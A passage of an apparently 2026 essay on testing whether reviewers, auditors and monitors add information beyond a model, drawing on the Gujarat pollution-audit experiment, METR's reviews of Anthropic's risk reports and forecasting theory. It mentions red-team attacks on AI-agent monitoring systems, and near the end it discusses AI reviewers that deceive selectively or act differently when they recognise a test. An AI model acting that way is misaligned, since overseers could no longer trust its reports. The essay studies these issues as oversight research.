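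A year without a catastrophe does not show whether a review was good. Suppose a company puts the risk of a catastrophe during the period each report covers at 1 per cent, while an evaluator puts it at 3 per cent. The chance of getting through five such periods without a catastrophe is about 95 per cent if the company is right and 86 per cent if the evaluator is right. Five periods without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the company's estimate, even if nobody had acted on the evaluator's warnings. It would also be unacceptable to wait for a catastrophe to score the forecasts.

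Evaluators also do work whose results can be checked quickly. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Engineers can check a vulnerability by reproducing it, without waiting for a real attack. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders with inside access can find what a company has missed. They do not show that the outsiders found anything an AI system would have missed. Testing that would require giving a model the same access and the same amount of time.

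### Scored predictions or arguments

One response to the lack of outcomes is to ask evaluators for predictions that can be scored soon. People remember their own forecasts generously, and writing down a number in advance prevents that. Because the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had given figures, Mowshowitz could point out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast is not clearly wrong, since METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, but it is precise enough to argue about. METR has done a pilot study of forecasts in this area, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

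Forecasts could also show how much inside access helps evaluators. Before Anthropic finishes training a model, one METR employee with access to internal data could forecast its scores on a set of benchmarks. A colleague could do the same from public information, and a simple trend line could provide a third forecast. If the employee with internal data beat the trend line and the colleague did not, access would be the likely reason. Anthropic could let METR publish how accurate each forecast was without publishing the scores. It would take many models to be sure, because one model's benchmark scores all depend on the same training run and so are not independent.

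The argument against relying on scores is that the verdict is often the least useful part of a review. METR (2026) examined the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The company and METR would have earned the same score for the same prediction, and METR would appear to have added nothing in a test that conditioned on the company's verdict. But METR did not think the report's evidence supported its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse answers, and counted one missing reply as a "no". It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence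 alone.

Corrections like these can improve the next report, whatever happens to the risk. A company that reached the right answer for bad reasons this time may reach the wrong answer next time by using the same reasons. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers and better leading indicators, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. A reader can check an argument about a miscounted reply without knowing METR's record.

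That defence of unscored judgement holds only if readers can see the argument. In the November assessment, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

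Scores matter most when readers get the conclusion without the reasons, as they do here. A record of accurate benchmark forecasts would give readers some grounds for trusting METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It would be much weaker evidence for METR's judgement of catastrophic risk, because someone can predict next quarter's test results very well and still overlook the way a system fails. A better check on that judgement would be for a second group of evaluators to see the same unredacted evidence and reach a conclusion before reading METR's.

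## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

The swap test scores what reviewers report, which may differ from what they know. Forecasters who want a good record have a strong reason to give their honest opinion, but auditors have less reason to do so when the client paying them wants a clean report. A series of clean reports may therefore result more from the auditor's wish to keep the fee than from what the inspection found.

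In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much it can matter that firms pay the auditors who inspect them. They ran a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, together with the state's pollution regulator.

### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. Some rules discourage cheating. For example, an audit firm may inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports.

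Factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers tested the reports' accuracy with *back-checks*, in which engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. For particles in chimney gas, auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories within the legal limit, and 73 per cent in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of factories were over the limit and 19 per cent were in that band. If factories had been keeping their emissions just within the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same bunching, so the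 auditors must have made up many of the readings.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

The experiment covered 473 factories. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings.
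- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers back-checked factories in both groups. These are approximate shares across all pollutants, worked out from the published estimates:

| | Usual scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
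| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed scheme, so the improvement did not come just from replacing worse auditors with better ones. The estimate of how much closer the same firm's readings came to the back-checks is less certain (p = 0.12), because fewer readings had a back-check.

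Factories responded to the reform by cutting pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to face severe action from the regulator. The regulator seldom took such action against a factory slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. A few extreme readings in the other group account for part of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

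Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution drifted down during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, since an auditor could take the extra money and still invent readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

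### The same auditors in the test's terms

To apply the swap test here, a researcher would use the factory's record (its industry, size, fuel and volume of wastewater) as the features, X. The judgement, Ŷ, is whether the auditor reported a reading within the limit, and the outcome, Y, is whether the back-check agreed. The private information, U, is what the auditor measured on the day, though the auditor may not have taken a measurement.

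Nobody has run this test, but the published averages show roughly how auditors would do on it under the usual scheme. For chimney particles, auditors reported violations at 7 per cent of factories when 59 per cent were over the limit. Even if every reported violation was real, they reported at most 12 per cent of the violations. Given 20 pairs of factories with identical records, one over the limit and one under it, an auditor reporting at that rate would give both factories in most pairs a clean report. That would leave two or three informative pairs, too few to pass the test. An auditor who measured properly and reported the results would produce 20 informative pairs and get nearly all of them right. For all pollutants together, auditors could have reported at most 35 per cent of violations under the usual scheme and 86 per cent under the reformed one.

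Using the auditors' numerical readings instead of their yes-or-no verdicts would not have helped much, because the auditors reported clean and dirty factories alike as just within the limit. This removed most of the differences between factories. If the auditors had instead understated every factory's pollution by the same amount, those differences would have remained, and the test could still have worked with the readings.

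Under the usual scheme, a failed test would have correctly shown that the auditors' reports added little for a regulator who already had the factory's record. But it would have been wrong to conclude that pollution auditors can't add information, because some of the same audit firms reported much more truthfully once someone other than the factory chose and paid them. At the usual fee of 24,000 rupees, it also made sense for auditors to skip the measurements, so some had no private information to report until the reform paid them to collect it.

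### Ignorance rarely passes, but knowledge can fail

A dishonest reviewer can fail the test on purpose much more easily than fake a pass. Suppose that cases with the same record have the same chance of each outcome, that no case affects another, and that every pair matches exactly. Suppose also that someone else settles the outcomes, after all the judgements are in and without seeing the judgements. Then a reviewer who knows nothing beyond the features passes no more often than the false-rejection rate allows, whatever strategy the reviewer uses.

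In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, the argument for the test assumes that an expert without private information treats identical cases alike, apart from chance. A reviewer who is trying to beat the test need not do that, and might deliberately approve one case and reject its twin. The proof can rely on the outcomes instead:

1. Fix the records, the pairs and all the judgements. The reviewer has no private information and has seen no outcomes, so knowing the judgements gives no further clue to the outcomes.
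2. Take any pair, with outcomes y and y′. The records are identical, so the outcomes were equally likely to fall the other way round: P(Y₁ = y, Y₂ = y′) = P(Y₁ = y′, Y₂ = y).
3. Swapping the two judgements changes the loss exactly as swapping the two outcomes would. Either way, each judgement ends up beside the other outcome.
4. The artificial datasets therefore give the losses that the reviewer would have had if the outcomes had fallen in other, equally likely ways. The real loss is one more draw from the same distribution, so it ranks among the best 5 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time.

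In symbols, for any threshold α,

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α, where p = (1 + number of k for which F(D_k) ≤ F(D₀)) / (K + 1)

This version counts every tie in full against the reviewer. Counting only half of them, as the swap test usually does, slightly favours the reviewer when there are few informative pairs.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the reviewer can change the number of informative pairs by giving twins different verdicts more or less often. But in each informative pair, the reviewer has an even chance of rejecting the right one.

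A knowledgeable reviewer, on the other hand, can always fail deliberately. If the reviewer repeats the model's answers, two cases with identical features get identical judgements, so there are no informative pairs. The reviewer could also toss a coin for every case. Less obvious sabotage works too when the sample is small. A reviewer who knows every answer but gives the wrong verdict on a random 40 per cent of cases would get about 69 per cent of informative pairs right. With ten informative pairs, passing requires at least nine correct, and this reviewer would have only about a 14 per cent chance of that.

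Under these conditions, passing the test is good evidence that a reviewer knows something, even if they badly wanted to pass. Failing is evidence of ignorance only if the reviewer was trying to report what they knew. They might not try, for example, because their client wants a clean report or because agreeing with the model is less work.

### Ways for an ignorant reviewer to pass

The guarantee against ignorance also has limits, and reviewers in ordinary jobs often work under conditions that break it.

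**Seeing earlier outcomes.** Suppose the share of faulty software changes rises from 10 to 50 per cent halfway through a year, and the test pairs early changes with late ones. A reviewer who follows the incident reports approves everything until faults become more common and rejects everything afterwards. Only the late change is faulty in 45 per cent of pairs, and only the early one in 5 per cent. The reviewer therefore gets 90 per cent of these informative pairs right without having read any code.

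Earlier outcomes can help a reviewer even when the fault rate is constant. A reviewer who knows which two cases will form a pair can approve one, wait for its outcome, and reject the other only if the first was sound. The pair is then informative only if the rejected case is faulty, so the reviewer gets every informative pair right. To prevent this, the analyst should collect all the judgements before revealing any outcome. The analyst should also pair cases from the same period, because someone who guessed the direction of a large drift would pass about half the time.

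A reviewer can pass the test without adding information if their comments influence the labels. Suppose a reviewer flags transcripts at random, and the person who decides which ones were harmful reads the reviewer's comments first. If that person labels 50 per cent of flagged transcripts harmful and 30 per cent of the others, the reviewer will get 70 per cent of informative pairs right, which would usually be enough to pass with 60 such pairs. Gujarat's regulator avoided this problem because the engineers who did the back-checks took their own readings, and their colleges could not audit the factories in the study.

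**Dropping cases afterwards.** A reviewer who guesses on 40 informative pairs may get 20 right and 20 wrong. If the reviewer can later have 10 of the wrong ones excluded as unclear or out of scope, the score becomes 20 to 10, with a p-value just under 5 per cent. Missing cases can bias the result even when nobody removes them on purpose. About 30 per cent of the factories in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the usual scheme, these included especially dirty factories.

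### Forecasters who pass tests without knowing anything

Economists have studied strategic experts for decades, and some of their results seem to contradict the asymmetry. Most of this work is about *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

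The forecaster tracks their own record and uses it to choose between two forecasts at random. Suppose it has rained on more than 40 per cent of the days when they forecast 40, and on fewer than 50 per cent of the days when they forecast 50. They now pick 40 or 50 at random. Rain would improve the record at 50 and worsen the record at 40, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the gains and losses nearly balance on average, whether or not it rains. Unless some forecast already has a perfect record, there is always a pair of neighbouring numbers like this, because it can't rain on fewer than 0 per cent of days or on more than 100.

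Alvaro Sandroni and others extended the result to a wide class of tests that judge forecasters only by their forecasts and the outcomes. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that a test open to such manipulation has "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". They also constructed a test that can't be manipulated this way, though many standard tests can.

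Comparing experts makes manipulation harder. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and an outsider doesn't know which. The outsider should start by forecasting 50 per cent, and the first toss cannot show that the forecaster is uninformed. If the coin favours heads, an expert who knows this will forecast 90 per cent each time. If it then lands heads in nine of ten tosses, the expert's forecasts gave that sequence about 40 times the probability that a constant forecast of 50 per cent did.

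Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, use this idea to explain why an informed rival reverses the negative results. With only one expert, a process chosen at random is equivalent to a single fixed process, so the random choice does nothing to make an ignorant expert fail. The choice matters once there is a rival who knows which process was chosen. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, described in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), checks each expert's forecasts separately for each combination of forecasts, such as the days when one expert says 70 per cent and the other says 30. A well-informed expert is certain to pass, and when one is present, an ignorant expert has no chance of passing except for an exceptional set of processes.

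| Test | What outcomes can do | Earlier outcomes visible? | Can an ignorant expert pass? | Does a truthful, informed expert pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, one expert | Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-calibration, with an informed rival | Anything | Yes | Only in exceptional cases | Yes |
| Swap test, exact matches | Identical cases have the same chances | No | No more often than the false-rejection rate | Only with something to add and enough cases |

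The results differ partly because the tests are designed to limit different errors. In the calibration literature, a type I error means failing a real expert, so a test has to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster can exploit this requirement to pass. For the swap test, a type I error means passing someone who adds nothing. The test doesn't guarantee that real experts pass, and it fails many of them when there are few cases.

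The assumptions about the outcomes also differ. A calibration test must allow for any sequence of outcomes, even one in which no two days have anything in common. The method above works only because the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. In the swap test, the judgements are made before the outcomes are known, and identical cases are assumed to have identical chances, so the analyst has something to compare each judgement with. A forecaster who says 50 per cent every day may be perfectly calibrated but would produce no informative pairs for the swap test.

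Other economists have also avoided the negative results by assuming more about the outcomes. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An ignorant expert cannot manipulate this test if the expert's theory must be learnable from data, as standard statistical models are, but no such test is possible if any theory is allowed. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, assumes the tester has beliefs about which processes are likely. A test that compares the expert with those beliefs separates informed experts from ignorant ones with high probability. The swap test makes a similar comparison by matching cases on a model's score, so the reviewer has to improve on the model's predictions.

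The weakness of calibration matters in practice because rewards for accuracy can share it. The bonus formula in Gujarat averaged the differences between auditors' readings and back-checks, so readings that were too high offset readings that were too low. In principle, an auditor who knew the typical level of each pollutant could have reported it everywhere and earned a good score without measuring anything. Payment also cannot reliably separate informed from uninformed experts who volunteer. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) discusses contracts whose payment depends on the outcome. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2007 that no contract can attract every informed forecaster while deterring the uninformed when expertise consists of knowing which model of the world is correct.

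### The selective liar

The guarantee against ignorance doesn't protect against a reviewer who knows the answers and lies about only a few of them. Suppose an auditor examines many pairs of AI systems with identical public records. In 200 pairs, one system has a minor flaw and the other doesn't, and the auditor tells them apart in 180. In ten other pairs, one system has a flaw that could do enormous damage, and the auditor finds it every time but approves both systems.

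The swap test gives a score of 180 to 20, with a p-value far below one in a billion. The auditor's ten lies don't affect this result, because a pair is uninformative when both systems are approved. Giving severe flaws a thousand times the weight in the loss would not help, since swapping two identical verdicts leaves any loss unchanged. Weighting would expose an auditor who approved the dangerous system in a pair and rejected the safe one. To catch this auditor, someone has to know which systems had severe flaws and check the verdicts on those systems separately.

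The auditor would indeed have private information, but an average over mostly routine cases wouldn't show that the auditor can be trusted with the rare ones. Auditors also have a motive to report honestly on minor matters, because doing so builds a reputation that makes their false reports more valuable. In Gujarat, the regulator punished the most extreme readings most severely, so factories had the most reason to pay auditors to lie about those.

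A calibration test does not detect this liar either. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who knows the true probabilities but gains by misreporting them. They show that, in the long run, the expert can pass the test by grouping cases with different probabilities and reporting their average, but cannot pass while misreporting the overall average. Suppose that 95 of 100 systems each have a 1 per cent risk of causing an accident and the other five each have a 41 per cent risk, so that the average risk is 3 per cent. An auditor who reports a 3 per cent risk for every system is perfectly calibrated but hides the five high-risk systems.

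### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Outside audits of AI companies are moving from voluntary practice to legal requirement. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of developers of the most capable models, and California is setting up a register of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

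The market so far looks more like Gujarat before the reform than after it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of voluntary audits under privately negotiated contracts, funded mostly by philanthropists and the developers. Brundage and colleagues argue that payment should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They suggest exploring payment by insurers, from a regulator-run pool, or through an industry levy. They don't recommend one option because there is little evidence on which works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

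The Gujarat experiment is useful evidence, though factories are very different from AI companies. It supports paying auditors from a central pool only in combination with assigning them to firms and independently checking their work. If developers still chose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency even if the pool paid the fees.

For some evaluators, access matters more than money. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it still needs them to give it access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to future models may soften their conclusions. Factories in the reformed group in Gujarat could not turn their auditors away, and an evaluator who takes no fee would benefit more from that rule than from the rest of the reform. The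 industry prefers to choose whether to admit assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate".

Friendship with a company's staff can influence evaluators much as payment from the company can. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Evaluators who share an office with the staff may learn much more but report less of what they learn. The swap test could show only the net effect of these two changes on their reports.

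The field is also small. Curi describes an evaluator who helped lead an outside investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and whose spouse, a researcher, later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says that the appointment came after the investigation ended. Strict rules against such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. In other industries, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor who worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet the looser limit and ten to meet the stricter one, and there are barely that many such developers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer or own shares in it could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

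An honest audit can still mislead if its scope is too narrow. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to examine only some of a system's safeguards and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Every statement in the report may be true, but if the developer chose the scope knowing where the problems were, the audit misses the cases that matter, just as the Gujarat audits missed the factories that never submitted an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit and to report what they left out and why.

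AI audits could use the back-checks for any claim that a second team can retest. If an auditor reports that a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, another team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning, and the auditor's pay could depend partly on accuracy. This would not work for a judgement about the risk of catastrophe, because a second team would have nothing to measure a week later. Paying auditors for accuracy on the claims that can be checked might also lead them to put less effort into the rest of the audit.

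A regulator could repeat the most informative comparison from Gujarat by having the same audit firms work for some developers under the usual terms and for others under new terms, with the firms assigned to developers and paid centrally. If a firm found more problems under the new terms, and a second team confirmed them, the usual terms would probably explain the difference. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, the trial would have to compare many audit tasks, and it would still be much less conclusive than the Gujarat trial, which had 473 factories.

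### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can be biased even if it isn't paid. A developer can try several models and instructions and keep the combination that raises the fewest objections, much as a factory might shop for an auditor. Training can also reward a model for approving whatever its users want approved. Such a reviewer may fail the swap test because of how the developer chose or trained it, even though the model could have detected the faults.

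The guarantee against ignorance also needs more care with an AI reviewer. The outcomes may be in the model's training data, or the model may find them in a web search. Either would break the condition that judgements come before outcomes. The analyst should use cases whose outcomes became known only after the reviewer had judged them, and should cut off the reviewer's web access.

A capable model could in principle deceive selectively, reporting accurately on routine work while leaving out a particular kind of harm. It might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that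 they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to notice.

AI reviewers are easier to test for bias than human auditors. An analyst can give the same model the same case many times, changing only the apparent client, the stakes or the likely consequences of a bad report. If the model's verdict changes with the client, something other than the evidence is affecting it. A human auditor who inspected the same factory twice would remember the first visit, which could affect the second verdict.

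## What data would show that human review adds nothing

Several results in the studies of radiologists, advisers, forecasters, raters and auditors could be mistaken for proof that people add nothing, but each has another explanation that a convincing study would have to rule out.

| Apparent sign that people add nothing | Another explanation | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists add nothing beyond the full image | This is true by definition of anyone who sees only the image | Comparison with models that a hospital could actually use |
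| An adviser's warnings have no correlation with failure | The warnings prevented the failures | Acting on a random subset of warnings |
| Forecasters and bots nearly tie | 99 questions leave a wide margin of error | More questions, and a score for the combined forecast |
| Sending uncertain items to raters gains 0.4 points | The study had a 5 per cent chance of detecting so small a gain | Many more items |
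| Pollution auditors pass nearly every factory | The factory chooses and pays them | Assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks |

Better study design can address most of these explanations, but a shortage of cases is harder to fix and affects nearly every study of human review.

### Why a failed test proves little

*Auditing for Human Expertise* uses simulations to estimate how many cases the swap test needs. In each simulated pair, the two cases had identical features but different outcomes, and the expert always gave them different verdicts. An expert who guessed would get half the pairs right.

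With 150 pairs drawn from 1,200 cases, the test had 80 per cent power to detect an expert who got about 60 per cent of pairs right, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With 25 pairs drawn from 200 cases, the expert had to get about 75 per cent right for the test to have the same power. In another simulation, with an expert who got 70 per cent right, raising the number of pairs from 20 to 40 increased power from about 50 to 80 per cent.

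These figures are optimistic because every simulated pair was informative, while only about 4 per cent of pairs among the emergency patients were. At that rate, a hospital would need about 7,700 patients to get 150 informative pairs.

With 25 informative pairs, an expert who gets 60 per cent right will fail the test nearly three times in four. If a reviewer was thought equally likely to be such an expert or to add nothing, a failed test should raise the probability that the reviewer adds nothing from 50 to only about 57 per cent. With 150 informative pairs, it would rise to about 83 per cent. But even with 150 pairs, an expert who gets 55 per cent right would fail about two times in three.

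### Showing that the gain is too small

*Equivalence testing* can show that a reviewer adds less than a stated amount, though no finite study can show that the reviewer adds exactly nothing. The analyst decides in advance on the smallest gain that would justify review. The confidence interval for the reviewer's gain must then lie entirely below that value. This reverses the burden of proof, because the test starts by assuming that review is worthwhile.

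Suppose a review costs $1 and avoiding a wrong verdict is worth $50. Review pays for itself only if it avoids at least 2 wrong verdicts per 100 cases, so the margin is 2 percentage points. The table shows three possible studies comparing the model alone with a rule that combines the model and the reviewer. In each study, the combined rule changes 5 per cent of the model's verdicts.

| Cases | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled | Net gain | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
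|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.8 points |
| 20,000 | 550 | 450 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

The studies with 200 and 2,000 cases both find no gain from review, but only the larger one justifies dropping the reviewer. The study with 20,000 cases finds a gain that chance cannot easily explain (p below 0.001), but it also shows that the gain is worth less than the review costs.

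That conclusion depends on whose losses count. If each wrong verdict costs customers $450 on top of the company's own $50, avoiding one is worth $500 and the margin falls to 0.2 points. The 20,000-case study then supports keeping the reviewer, because the lower limit of its estimate is 0.24 points. A company that counts only its own losses when setting the margin may therefore drop a review that its customers would want it to keep.

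The result also applies only to the rule used to combine the two judgements. A poor rule can discard useful information, so the analyst should develop a good one on separate cases before the study begins.

### When harm is rare

Much of the review of AI systems looks for things that hardly ever happen. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, that all the cases look the same to the model, and that a reviewer flags 1 in 100 at random. If the analyst pairs the cases at random, the probability that a pair is informative is

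(2 × 0.001 × 0.999) × (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. This multiplies the chance that exactly one of the two cases is harmful by the chance that the reviewer flags exactly one.

Now take a reviewer who flags half of the harmful cases and 1 per cent of the rest. The probability becomes

(2 × 0.001 × 0.999) × (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000, and the reviewer gets 99 per cent of these informative pairs right. With 100,000 cases, the random reviewer would produce about 2 informative pairs and the good reviewer about 50.

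The test's power depends on the number of harmful cases. Almost every harmful case has a harmless partner, but each can produce at most one informative pair, however many harmless cases the analyst adds. If ties count in full against the reviewer, the reviewer needs at least five informative pairs to pass. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful cases would need about 13 harmful cases, or roughly 13,000 cases in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of getting at least five informative pairs.

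Showing that human review adds nothing takes far more data than showing that it adds something. If a reviewer misses all 10 harmful cases in a sample, the true catch rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 3 per cent would take 100 harmful cases, all missed. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, that means reviewing about 100,000 cases.

### Planting known cases

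A company that can't wait for 100 harmful cases to occur can plant some among the ordinary ones, which researchers call seeding. With 100 planted cases, it can measure a catch rate of 50 per cent to within about 10 percentage points.

The company has to adjust the results for ordinary conditions. Suppose 1 case in 10 is harmful during the trial, and the reviewer again flags half of the harmful cases and 1 per cent of the rest. About 85 per cent of the flags will be correct. At the ordinary rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 5 per cent will be correct, and the reviewer's colleagues may start to ignore them. Reviewers may also be more alert when they find something every hour than when they find something twice a year. Planted cases should therefore be rare, and reviewers shouldn't know which ones they are.

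The bigger limitation is that seeding tests only the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. If the model and the reviewer both catch 100 planted password leaks, the reviewer is probably redundant for catching them. The trial doesn't show whether the reviewer is also redundant for other harms, such as an AI agent quietly changing a supplier's bank details.

This limitation probably makes people look less useful than they are. The easiest cases to plant are copies of known failures, and a developer has usually been able to train its model on those. People may be most useful for failures that nobody anticipated. A company could reduce the problem by having an outside team invent harms that neither the model's developers nor the reviewers have seen, and reporting the catch rate for each kind separately. It should also compare catch rates on planted and real cases of the same kind, since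 a large difference would suggest the planted ones are unrealistic.

### What a judgement is worth

Catch rates and p-values leave out the stakes. An ideal decision-maker's payoff, with and without the human judgement, includes them. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, write the difference as

R(AI's prediction and human judgement) − R(AI's prediction alone)

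where R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has the information in brackets. In later work, Guo and colleagues call this difference the *agent-complementary information value*. They illustrate payoffs with an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one costs 100, carrying one on a dry day costs 50, and the other two combinations cost nothing. It is therefore best to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in three.

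Suppose the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain, and a neighbour who is good at reading the sky also gives an opinion. The chance of rain is 75 per cent when the neighbour expects it, which is half the time, and 45 per cent otherwise. Over 200 such days, the swap test would produce about 26 informative pairs. The neighbour would get about 21 of them right, for a p-value of about 0.001. But taking an umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above one in three, so the best decision is always to take it, and the neighbour's opinion is worth nothing. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day cost 100, the same as getting wet, it would be better to leave it at home when the neighbour expected a dry day, and the same opinion would be worth 5 a day on average.

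A rare catch can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a year that a monitoring model has approved, and on average one of them does $10 million of damage. Blocking a harmless action costs $200, and having a person review an action costs $2. Without a reviewer, the company should let every action through, because the expected damage per action is $100, which is less than the cost of blocking it.

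Now suppose reviewers catch half of the damaging actions and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest. A flagged action is harmless 99.95 per cent of the time, but its expected damage is about $5,000, so the company should block it. On average, review catches one damaging action every two years, which prevents $5 million of damage a year. It costs $400,000 a year, half for the reviews and half for blocking harmless actions.

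The swap test would be nearly useless here, because the company would get only one informative pair every two years. An equivalence test would be no better. Review breaks even when it catches 4 per cent of damaging actions. To show that the true rate is lower, the company would need at least 74 damaging actions, and reviewers would have to miss all of them. At one damaging action a year, that would take more than seventy years.

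Guo and colleagues estimate the value of human judgement from past cases by training predictors with and without it, choosing the best action according to each, and comparing the average payoffs. The predictors' probabilities have to be accurate, so the analyst should check them on cases not used for training. When people can't agree on the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether one source of information is better under every reasonable scoring rule.

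One application of the method used chest X-rays to predict the results of blood tests for heart problems. Adding radiologists' written reports improved the predictions of each of five image models. Because the outcome came from blood tests, shared habits among radiologists could not have produced this improvement by themselves. But the predictions were judged by squared error, which counts any improvement in the probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the reports would change anyone's treatment.

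People can get much less from information than an ideal decision-maker would. In a study of deepfake videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, and people's initial judgements contained about 15 per cent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their revised judgements contained only about 30 per cent. In a separate experiment on house prices, Guo and colleagues gave people one of two equally accurate models, one of which had about twice as much information to add to human guesses. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other.

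### Replacing people who make more errors

A hospital might prefer the simpler rule of replacing any doctor who makes more errors than an algorithm. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, developed such a rule using data from free health checks in China for couples planning to have a child. Doctors judged whether a pregnancy would be risky, and the records later showed whether the birth was abnormal. The researchers compared an algorithm with 584 doctors who each assessed more than 300 couples.

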